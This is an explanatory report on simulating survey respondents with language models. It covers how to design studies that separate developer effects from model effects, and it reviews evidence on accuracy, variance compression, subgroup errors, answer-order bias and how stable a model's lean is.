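Estimating a developer effect requires several developers with at least two models each. Every model should answer the same questions several times, for the same personas and with the same set of wordings, which statisticians call a crossed design. The questions should come from a recent human survey, preferably one whose results were published after the models were trained, so that no model can reproduce them from its training data.

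A study using two models from each of four developers, with 30 questions, 500 personas, five wordings and two runs, would require 1.2 million answers. That is feasible, since Helm and Priebe made 1.5 million requests for their study of sneakers and boots.

Several studies have used parts of this design. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) ran each question ten times to measure noise and under 30 prompt variants to measure the effect of wording, then compared the average answers across models. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, rotated models across the personas of a simulated social network so that a persona's popularity would not be mistaken for an effect of its model. But they used only one model per developer, so their results cannot separate model effects from developer effects. *Replicating Human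 Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) used two models from each of five families, but one in each pair was a reasoning model and the other was not, so differences within a family may reflect the type of model.

The models should also be comparable. Bosnjakovic's set included a flagship model from Anthropic but mostly smaller, faster ones from Google, so part of the difference between the developers may be due to product tier. Matching models by size and release date would reduce this problem.

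Researchers can check whether a gap between developers could be due to chance with a permutation test, which shuffles the developer labels and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. The four models in the example can be divided into pairs in only three ways.

| Division | Averages | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| +6, +4 and +1, −1 (actual) | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| +6, +1 and +4, −1 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 2 |
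| +6, −1 and +4, +1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 |

The actual division has the largest gap of the three possible divisions. This would happen by chance one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3, and even a larger gap between these four models could not lower it. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) gives the general formula for the number of ways to assign labels, G!/(G₁!(G − G₁)!), where G is the number of models and G₁ is the number from one developer. For four models this gives six, because each division can carry the labels A and B in two ways. With three models per developer, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, and with four it is about 0.03. Adding developers lowers the minimum faster. Eight models from four developers, two from each, can be divided into pairs in 105 ways, which allows a p-value of about 0.01.

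A conventional t-test makes stronger assumptions, but its 95 percent confidence interval for the five-point gap in the example still runs from −1 to +11 points, which includes zero. Collecting millions of answers from the same models would not narrow this range, because each model counts as a single data point about its developer. MacKinnon and colleagues make the same point about grouped data in general, where the unit of inference is the group rather than the observation.

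They also warn that permutation tests are not always exact. Nobody assigns models to developers at random, and one developer's models may differ systematically from another's in size or age, or vary more among themselves. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (Hagemann, 2019) presents an adjusted test for groups with unequal variability. It performs well with at least four groups on one side and a similar number on the other, which again means about four models each when comparing two developers.

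### Which terms are fixed and which are random

An analyst must decide whether each conclusion should cover only the cases tested or also cases left out of the study. The first choice means treating a term as fixed, and the second means treating it as random, with the tested cases regarded as a sample.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats questions and prompt wordings as random, because researchers could equally well have used others. It treats models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately and have no wider population of models in mind. That is reasonable when a researcher wants to know how a particular set of models performs. A claim about a developer's house effect is broader, because it also has to cover the developer's next model. An analysis of house effects can treat developers as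 fixed, since readers want to know about OpenAI or Google by name, but it has to treat the models within each developer as random.

| Term | Treatment | What reduces its uncertainty or noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Fixed | A better human benchmark |
| Developer effect | Fixed | It is the quantity to estimate |
| Model effect | Random | More models per developer |
| Developer-by-question effect | Random | More questions |
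| Prompt effect | Random | More wordings |
| Repeat noise | Random | More runs |

If models from one developer vary with a standard deviation of two points, the average of two models has a standard error of 1.4 points, no matter how many personas they simulate.

Treating models as random or fixed can change how reliable a study looks. Kishore generated artificial data in which three models rated 120 short texts under four prompts. The reliability of the combined ratings was 0.93 with models treated as random and 0.98 with models treated as fixed. The higher figure is correct only for a claim about those three models.

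Treating developers as random would require estimating how much developers vary in general, and there are too few of them to do that well. In Kishore's data, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95 percent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Rules of thumb for the minimum number of groups range from 5–8 in ecology to 30–50 in sociology, according to *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022). Bosnjakovic had six developers. Researchers can still estimate each named developer's lean, with a wide interval, but they have little basis for saying how large such leans usually are.

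### Keeping prompt wording out of the result

Leaving out one of the random terms makes results look too certain, and collecting more data makes this worse. Messing tested the problem on 4,676 contests between pairs of chatbot answers, with language models as judges. He wanted to estimate the average over all his judges and prompts. When he used one judge and one prompt, the usual 95 percent intervals were about right for 100 contests. At 2,000 contests they contained that average only 78 percent of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for that particular judge and prompt.

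Helm and Priebe found a similar failure in simulated surveys. They wrote 50 versions of a sentence about wanting to buy sneakers, split them into two halves, and tested whether simulated shoppers preferred one half to the other. Both halves described the same product, so a sound test should have found a difference only about 5 percent of the time. Two standard tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, found a difference more than 80 percent of the time in some configurations. These tests assume that the shoppers answer independently, but a wording that makes one simulated shopper more likely to answer "yes" tends to have the same effect on the others, so 50 of them provide much less evidence than 50 independent shoppers would.

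One solution is to average the difference between two messages over all personas, separately for each wording, and then randomly flip the signs of these averages to see what chance could produce. This keeps the rate of false alarms near 5 percent, but it requires many wordings, because five allow only 32 patterns of signs. With 50 personas and 100 queries per persona for each product, the test detected the preference of Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model in every trial when 20 wordings were run five times each, but in only 49 percent of trials when five wordings were run 20 times each.

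Helm and Priebe's test compares two messages within one model, so it cannot by itself detect a developer effect. To compare developers on the same principle, researchers can average each model's errors over personas, wordings and runs, then shuffle the developer labels across models, keeping each model's results together. Shuffling individual answers would count one model's lean thousands of times, as if each answer were independent evidence.

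## How closely simulated respondents match real ones

A three-point difference between two developers' models matters less if both miss public opinion by 15 points. The size of the error depends on what researchers measure. A simulation can get a national percentage right while getting Republicans and Democrats wrong, or rank ten campaign messages correctly while predicting twice the real effect for each.

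### Overall percentages

Some of the most detailed comparisons come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. It therefore has a commercial interest in simulations failing, but it publishes its prompts and question wordings.

Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, asked 2,000 American adults questions from pollsters and market researchers, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer as the same people. On 52 single-answer questions, the simulated percentage choosing each option was off by 14.5 points on average. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. GPT-5.2 came within 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests was acceptable, but missed by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees. Knowing a person's party and past vote helps a lot in predicting their answer to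 the first question, but very little with the second.

Morris and Leff left questions that allowed several answers out of the average because the model's answers matched people's so poorly. People chose one of the options 40 percent of the time, but the model never chose it.

A later Verasight test did much better, with an average error of 6.6 points over 16 questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could. They drew 1,000 people from census records, used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology and 2024 vote, and asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer. Despite the title, these personas combined several sources of data, so none was a digital twin of a particular person.

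The simulation was most accurate on questions that pollsters already ask constantly. It missed by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress and by 2.1 points on Donald Trump's approval, close to the sampling error in a real poll of 1,000 people. It missed by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained.

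Some of this error came from the personas rather than the language model. Morris and colleagues estimated each persona's party, ideology and other political traits, and those estimates were off by about 3.6 points on average. Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7.

Asking a model for the national figure directly, without personas, does not necessarily produce more accurate results. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined predictions that models made during the 2024 presidential campaign. All nine model configurations compared overstated Kamala Harris's favorability relative to five polls. The median prediction was about 60 percent, some 10 to 15 points above the polls' average. Errors for Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Internet access did not consistently improve the predictions.

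### Memory and the 2026 midterms

Most tests of simulated respondents use surveys and elections that were over before the model's training ended, so the training text may include news stories about the results or even the survey's own tables. If a model reproduces the 2020 vote, it may have learned how different kinds of people vote, or it may just have memorized the outcome. This problem, called training-data leakage, makes a model look more accurate than it will be on a new question. It could also hide a house effect, because two developers' models might agree on old surveys whose results both had learned but disagree on a new one.

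The cleanest solution is to make the predictions before the outcome is decided. In its Senate test, Verasight froze its forecasts for the 14 races five weeks before Election Day 2026. It then compared both the forecasts and polling averages from the same date with preliminary returns as of November 5.

| | Simulation (GPT-6-sol) | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
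| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Error left after removing the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared total error equals the squared lean plus the squared remainder. All these errors are in the margin between the two candidates, so they are twice as large as the errors in one candidate's share of the vote. For example, if a forecast gives the Republican 52 percent and the result is 50, the share is off by two points and the margin by four.

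The polls were slightly more accurate than the simulation. Fourteen races from a single election can't establish how the two methods generally compare, especially when a single national lean accounts for about half of the simulation's squared error and a third of the polls'. Still, the simulation was no more accurate than ordinary polls even on an election, which ought to suit it because party loyalty predicts most votes and campaigns generate enormous amounts of text.

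Jonaitis and colleagues simulated that year's House elections and got an error in the other direction. They gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read, and then took the model through the mental stages of answering a survey question. Personas with only demographic traits underestimated the Democratic lead, but these additions overcorrected, producing a lead of 18.7 points, against 8.7 in the polling average.

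Jonaitis and colleagues measured that ten-point gap against polls, not votes, so it is not directly comparable with Verasight's results. If House polls were also too Republican, the simulation's true error was smaller than ten points. But the two projects show why it is not useful to say in general that language models lean left or right in election forecasts. In the same election year, one simulation came out too Republican and another apparently too Democratic, with different personas, prompts and races.

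### Variance compression

In variance compression, simulated respondents differ less from one another than real people do. Suppose half of a group rates a politician 20 out of 100 and the other half 80, for an average of 50. A simulation in which everyone gives a rating between 45 and 55 can average 50 too, but it describes a public that hardly disagrees.

In 2023, a team of political scientists had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) play each of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies 30 times, rating how warmly that person felt toward groups such as Muslims, conservatives and Republicans. The average ratings were fairly close to the human ones, but the spread was often much too small. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one had a standard deviation of 16.1 points in the simulation and 31.4 among real people.

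A researcher using the ChatGPT data to plan a survey would estimate that 33 respondents were enough to detect whether that partisan gap had grown since 2012. With the human data, the estimate would be almost ten times as high. The simulation overstated the change and understated how much people's opinions varied, and both errors reduce the estimated sample size.

Part of the problem comes from asking for one answer at a time. If 60 percent of people in a group favor a policy and the model gives the most likely answer for each person, the simulation shows 100 percent in favor. Aaron Smith at Pew likewise found that synthetic respondents made some answers nearly universal. Always choosing the most likely answer could also exaggerate differences between developers. If one developer's model puts support within a group at 52 percent and another's puts it at 48, the first simulation would show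 100 percent support and the second would show none.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini to simulate how 20 groups, defined by race, gender and ideology, would answer 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. In the first method, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of the group. The standard deviation of its answers was on average 0.423 lower than among real people. In the second, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option, and the standard deviation was 0.042 too high. The second method also came closer to the group's average answer in 73 percent of comparisons. Leakage of the survey data into the training data may have helped, since the survey data came out seven months before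 the model's training cutoff, but both methods used the same model and would have had the same advantage.

More information in the prompt can make compression worse. When Morris and colleagues gave every persona a briefing on current news, the personas converged on the briefing and lost much of their individual variation. Newer models have not eliminated the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans and still found too little variation.

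### When a good average hides bad subgroups

In the 16-question test by Morris and colleagues, the national error was 6.6 points, but the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The national error was smaller because errors about different groups partly canceled. The model's estimates for each party's supporters were closer to an even split than their real answers were.

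Verasight's Senate simulation also understated the differences between demographic groups, although their direction usually matched the CNN Voter Poll, with a correlation of 0.79. The largest errors were for young voters, independents who leaned to neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3's results for independents in 2020 were also poor.

Other simulations have the opposite fault. In the 2023 ChatGPT test, simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and the errors for partisan groups often reached 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found similar exaggeration in two Anthropic Claude models and two Meta Llama models. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries.

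The main measure was the share of the variation in answers that a trait explains. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but as much as 67 percent in the simulations. Variance compression alone inflates this measure, because if all simulated conservatives give one answer and all simulated liberals give a slightly different one, politics explains all of the variation. But the gaps between groups were also too large. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. On whether the government should provide for everyone, real groups with different levels of education differed by less than five points, while the simulated groups differed by 74.

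When Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked which group held a view most strongly, Sonnet picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. A company that used such results to choose which customers to target would often choose the wrong group.

It is unclear why some simulations exaggerate group differences and others shrink them. Verasight recorded probabilities, which preserve some of a persona's uncertainty, whereas the gaps just described came from single answers. But Sonnet also overstated the influence of group membership when it gave probabilities, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation. No general correction is available, because widening group differences would improve Verasight's estimates but make Sonnet's worse.

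### Predicting what one person will say

Simulating particular people requires more than an accurate group average. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park et al., 2024) built digital twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The twins reproduced participants' General Social Survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants did when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80 percent of their answers and their twins match 68 percent, the twins' relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85 percent. This adjustment is reasonable because a twin can't be expected to be more consistent than the person it simulates. The start-up Simile grew out of this work.

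Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, raised several objections. The interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much they overlapped with the test questions. The model may also have seen results from the General Social Survey, because the survey is well known. And Park and colleagues calculated their correlations across questions for each person. Nearly everyone approves of certain things more than others, so a twin that gives typical answers can score well without capturing anything distinctive about its person.

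Peng and colleagues tested twins on new questions using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. They invited these people back for 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked their twins the same questions. Accuracy is one minus the average gap between person and twin, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

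| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers score. Adding hundreds of answers to a persona with 14 traits barely improved accuracy, but it did improve the correlation, so the twins captured a little individuality. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying ten people.

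Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared their four models with an even simpler method, a table that looks up the most common answer among people with similar demographic traits. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and the best model only matched it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2 percent. On the international questions, the table scored 38.8 percent, while the models scored between 17.0 and 24.9 percent when they gave single answers. Sonnet did best when asked for probabilities, but reached only 27.7 percent. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the conclusion.

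The comparison somewhat favored the table and the regression, which were built from thousands of real answers to the same questions, while the models had none of those answers in their prompts. No such table exists for a question that nobody has asked. The comparison is still useful for judging advertised accuracy, because a simulation that cannot beat the table on old questions gives no evidence that it captures anything specific to individuals. The test used only short demographic personas, so it does not rule out better results from interviews or further training.

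### Relations between answers

Social scientists often care more about what predicts an opinion than about how many people hold it. For example, they may ask whether education predicts warmth toward immigrants among people of the same party and income. A regression coefficient measures such a link while holding the other traits constant.

In the 2023 ChatGPT test, 48 percent of the coefficients from simulated data differed significantly from those in the human data. Of these, 32 percent had the opposite sign, or roughly 15 percent of all coefficients. The links with ideology were the most accurate.

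The results were also hard to reproduce. When the team repeated an April 2023 prompt in July, the coldest ratings were noticeably warmer. OpenAI had updated the model on June 25, and a run earlier in June had stayed much closer to the April answers.

Models much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo still have this difficulty. In their Singapore simulation, Lam and colleagues mapped answers about immigration and ethics, placing two answers close together if the same people tended to choose both. GPT-5.4's averages were moderately accurate, but its map looked little like the human one. A simulation can therefore get the average answer to each question about right while combining answers in ways that real Singaporeans don't.

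### Treatment effects

Simulations have been most successful at predicting the results of experiments. In a typical survey experiment, one group reads a message, another does not, and the treatment effect is the difference between their answers. If a model's answers are ten points too high in both groups, the error cancels out, just as a constant polling error does not affect a trend. A model can therefore estimate how much a message changes opinion accurately even if it gets the level of opinion wrong.

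*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated the participants in each condition, and the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects.

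Leakage does not explain this result, because correlations remained high for experiments whose results were not yet public at GPT-4's training cutoff. They also remained high with prominent open-weight models, so the success was not limited to OpenAI's models.

However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who reviewed the study. Correlation does not detect this kind of error. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Such a model could help a campaign choose the best message but would greatly overestimate its effect. Bickley also notes that averaging the model's forecasts with human ones gave better predictions than either alone.

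Accuracy was lower on harder material. In a second collection of 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. *The AI interviewer* summarizes work by Cui and colleagues, who had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. To reproduce an interaction, the model has to get more than one effect right.

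Field experiments measure what people do outside a survey. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments. The predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

Training on human data can improve such predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model further on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies it had never seen became 36 percent more aligned with human answers. A simulation firm that adds this kind of training changes the model's errors, so tests of the developer's original model may not show the lean that the firm's customers see.

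## Evidence that results depend on which model answers

Most tests of silicon sampling have used a single language model, usually OpenAI's latest. Some researchers have given the same survey to different models, and the results differ a great deal. The largest well-documented gap, however, is between models from the same company.

### Several models from one developer

In June 2025 Verasight surveyed 1,500 American adults, and Morris then had several OpenAI models answer as the same 1,500 people. Each persona included the person's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. He weighted the real and simulated samples identically, so neither the personas nor the weights could explain a difference between two models.

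On Donald Trump's job approval, the average error across the five possible answers, from "strongly approve" to "don't know," ranged from 4 percentage points for the best model to 23 for the worst. To match the poll, about 10 percent of the best model's simulated respondents would have to change their answers, compared with about 58 percent of the worst model's.

The two errors also set a minimum for how far apart the models were. If one model's percentages are 4 points from the poll on average and another's are 23 points from it, the two models must differ from each other by at least 19 points on average. Another developer's model could therefore differ from OpenAI's best model by 15 points and still be closer to it than OpenAI's worst model was.

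The best model was the small GPT-4o-mini. Morris later tried o3 and GPT-5, which were newer and more capable, and both did worse. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, moving to GPT-5, with step-by-step reasoning and more data about each respondent, did not reliably make the answers more accurate. Morris and colleagues had no more success with newer models in 2026. A good score for one OpenAI model is therefore weak evidence of how well the next one will do.

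A model's accuracy on one poll question is also weak evidence that it will be accurate on the next. GPT-4o-mini came out best partly because Morris compared several models on the same poll, and doing best there did not make it accurate elsewhere. Morris also asked about limiting local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, a proposal then associated with the "Abundance Agenda" in Democratic politics.

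| Answer | Real respondents | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The average error here is about 21 points, nearly as large as the worst model's error on Trump. The missing "don't knows" account for only part of it, because 39 percent of real people who had an opinion wanted to limit zoning rules, and the simulation was still 20 points too high.

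On Trump approval, too, the OpenAI models almost never answered "don't know," although 3 percent of real people did. "Don't know" answers were the main source of house effects in Tom Smith's comparisons of survey organizations, but in Morris's test the models all gave too few of them, so comparing the models with one another could not have revealed the error.

Adding examples to the prompt changed the error less than switching models did. When Morris added 50 real people's descriptions and answers, GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 4 points to 6, and the correlation between real and simulated opinion across demographic groups fell from 0.93 to 0.81. The range between models was 19 points, though other changes to the prompt might have mattered more.

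### Models from different developers

Some errors recur across developers. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They found severe homogenization, meaning the simulations underrepresented minority opinions.

They also found that the simulations lacked structural consistency, meaning that accuracy at one level of demographic detail did not carry over to another. Suppose a model puts support for a policy at 60 percent among younger women and 40 percent among older women, and the two groups are equally large. Its figure for all women should be 50 percent. If it gives 65 percent when the persona is described only as "a woman," the answers contradict each other. This complicates any estimate of a house effect, since two teams using the same model could find different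 leans because one wrote more detailed personas.

Pew Research Center examined the effect of the AI model as part of its September 2026 test of digital twins. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. In Morris's results, GPT-4o-mini also did poorly for Black adults, putting their disapproval of Trump at 85 percent when the poll found 70 percent. His average error across demographic groups was 8 points, twice the national error, so a comparison of developers should include errors by group as well as the national figure.

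Researchers have begun to vary the model and the procedure together. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr surveyed a human sample about plant-based meat alternatives in each of three weekly waves, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemini. For some datasets, a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents. For others, the model built respondents one after another, or first wrote diverse personas and then expanded them into a larger sample. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), in the newsletter of the research consortium that published the study, reports that synthetic samples could become good at reproducing their own results without becoming equally good at reproducing those of humans.

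A repeatable difference between two simulations is therefore not evidence that either is accurate, and the difference may not come entirely from the models. Three models, three procedures and three weeks make 27 combinations, but there were only 21 datasets, so some combinations were not covered. If one model appears more often with the better procedure, a simple average will make that model look better than it is.

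*Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a student dissertation, avoids this problem by covering every combination of two countries, three models and three levels of detail in the prompt. It compares the resulting 18 datasets with answers from 600 people in the United States and Egypt. This design can separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, and show whether a model that simulates Americans well also simulates Egyptians well. But the three models, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4, each come from a different developer, so the design cannot separate model effects from developer effects.

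### Answers without a persona

The evidence that developers leave a recognizable mark is stronger for models' default opinions. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) asked models from several parts of the world to describe many politically important people, then measured how favorable each description was. The judgments differed by region, for example between American and Chinese models. They also differed among American models, particularly on progressive values, and a single model's judgments could change with the language of the prompt.

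The regional result is broader than a house effect. If Chinese models as a group judge a dissident more harshly than American models do, knowing the country helps predict a model's answer, and knowing the developer is useful only if it improves that prediction. A lean measured in English also may not hold when the same model simulates respondents in Arabic.

These differences may not appear when the models play personas. A model's default opinions are most likely to affect a simulation when the persona provides little information about the answer. Suppose two models differ by 30 points when they answer without a persona. If each uses its default for a fifth of simulated respondents and they agree about the rest, their survey results will differ by 6 points.

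That could happen more often on zoning than on Trump, since a persona's party predicts views on zoning less well. But Morris's large zoning error doesn't prove that it did, because GPT-4o-mini may instead have guessed badly about each kind of person. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking the model many questions both with and without personas, then checking whether the errors with personas lean toward the model's default answers.

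### Answer order

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2023), raises the most serious objection to comparing models through surveys. The researchers gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect basic facts about the population. The models tended to choose answers because of an option's position or label, such as the letter A. When the researchers randomized the order of the options, the answers moved toward an even split among them, whatever the model's size or training text.

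This can create an apparent house effect even when the models don't differ in their support for a policy. Suppose one model picks the first of two answers 90 percent of the time and another picks it 60 percent of the time, regardless of what the answers are. If "favor" always comes first, the models appear to differ by 30 points in their support. If the order is randomized, both average 50 percent support.

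Even after randomization, such models can seem to represent some groups better than others. A model that picks at random will closely match a group that splits 52 to 48 but be far off for one that splits 90 to 10. Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors found that models appeared closest to the groups whose answers were nearest to an even split. A researcher could mistake this pattern for a political or demographic lean.

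Their main test did not ask the models to play personas, and many of the models were much weaker than current ones. Morris guarded against the problem by reversing the order of the approval scale at random and requiring the model to return the text of its answer instead of a letter. The correlation of 0.93 shows that GPT-4o-mini still reproduced much of the difference between demographic groups, which random answers would not have done.

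Random answers don't explain why the worst OpenAI model did so badly, either. In the real poll, 42 percent approved of Trump, 55 percent disapproved and 3 percent did not know. Picking evenly among the five answers would give an average error of at most 23 points, and only if everyone who approved had chosen the same approving answer and everyone who disapproved had chosen the same disapproving one. With any realistic division between "strongly" and "somewhat," random picking would have had a smaller error than the worst model.

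A preference for the first answer is harder to rule out, because reversing a scale, unlike shuffling it, only ever puts the two end answers first. If a model always picked the first answer, averaging over both orders would show half the country strongly approving and half strongly disapproving. This error could be large, and the average alone cannot distinguish it from a mistaken view of the public.

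Randomizing the answer order does not make models fully comparable either. Suppose two models would both answer "favor" for 70 percent of personas if order had no influence, but model C picks the first answer regardless of content in half of its runs and model D does so in a tenth. If the only answers are "favor" and "oppose" and each comes first half the time, C will answer "favor" in about 60 percent of runs and D in about 68 percent.

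| Model | "Favor" listed first | "Favor" listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 85% | 35% | 60% |
| D | 73% | 63% | 68% |

The averages differ by eight points even though the models would agree if order had no influence. Randomizing the order removes the advantage of being listed first, but it also pulls both results toward 50 percent, C's more than D's. In the two middle columns, C's answers change by 50 points with the order and D's by only 10. These changes equal the shares of runs in which each model ignores the content. An analyst who saw only the averages might report a house effect, but one who kept the two orders separate could recover the 70 percent for both models.

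### Differences between models and between developers

For simulated surveys, there is much better evidence that results differ between models than that they differ between developers, mainly because of which models the studies tested. The table shows these choices, including those in the test by Chen, Zhu and Zheng from the previous section.

| Test with simulated respondents | Developers | Models compared |
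|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1 | Several from OpenAI |
| Li and colleagues | 2 | One from OpenAI, three from Meta |
| *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research* | 3 | One each from OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic |
| Chen, Zhu and Zheng | 2 | Two each from Anthropic and Meta |

Morris's test can show how much one developer's models differ from each other, but not whether they share anything that other companies' models lack. Li and colleagues can compare Llama models of different sizes, but GPT-4 is their only OpenAI model, so they cannot tell how typical it is of OpenAI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng had two models from each developer, the minimum needed to separate differences between developers from differences among one developer's models. With so few models, a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/3, and the clearest result was that both developers' models exaggerated the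 differences between groups.

Buyl and colleagues' results, like Bosnjakovic's, make a developer effect plausible, but they concern default behavior rather than persona surveys. Even a large gap between one GPT model and one Claude model in a persona survey would not be enough to show a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI's own models differed by 19 points on Trump approval.

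## Whether a model's lean holds across questions and over time

Subtracting a known house effect improves an estimate only if the effect is stable. An effect measured in one simulated survey may not hold in the next if the subject or the model version changes.

### From question to question

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) argue that language models show "machine bias", meaning that they misrepresent people but the groups they favor change arbitrarily with the topic and the model. *Synthetic social data* (2025) contrasts this with the "social bias hypothesis" that models mainly reflect the views of dominant social groups. If Boelaert and colleagues are right, most of a model's error is specific to the question, and researchers cannot correct it by subtracting a constant lean.

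An average can hide such errors. Suppose researchers test two models on four questions and get these errors, in percentage points:

| Question | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in doctors | +9 | +3 |
| Paid leave | −9 | +2 |
| Zoning reform | −7 | +4 |
| School vaccination | +7 | +3 |
| Average lean | 0 | +3 |
| Average size of error | 8 | 3 |
| Average size after subtracting the lean | 8 | 0.5 |

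Model E has no lean but is wrong by at least seven points on every question, while subtracting Model F's lean removes most of its error. If a model's errors scatter around its lean with standard deviation s, and researchers estimate the lean from n questions, the typical error on a new question after correction is s√(1 + 1/n), or about 10 points for E and 1 point for F.

Boelaert and colleagues based their evidence for machine bias on three waves of the World Values Survey, using questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They sorted respondents into 687 groups (639 for ideology) by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and gave the models an interview-style prompt for each group. *Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) describes this design and reproduces the results from the original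 materials.

They scored the model's answers by how much of their distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the human distribution. If 30 percent of the answers on a four-point scale have to move one step, the distance is 0.3 divided by the scale's three steps, or 0.1. The maximum distance is 1.

Da Silva and colleagues applied the same test to newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Over 164 combinations of model variant, question and way of recording answers, the typical distance was about 0.17, equivalent to half the answers on a four-point scale being one step off. The models did much worse at reproducing which groups resemble each other. The median score was about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means the similarities and differences between simulated groups follow the same pattern as those between real groups. Even models that produced enough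 variation between groups usually assigned it to the wrong groups.

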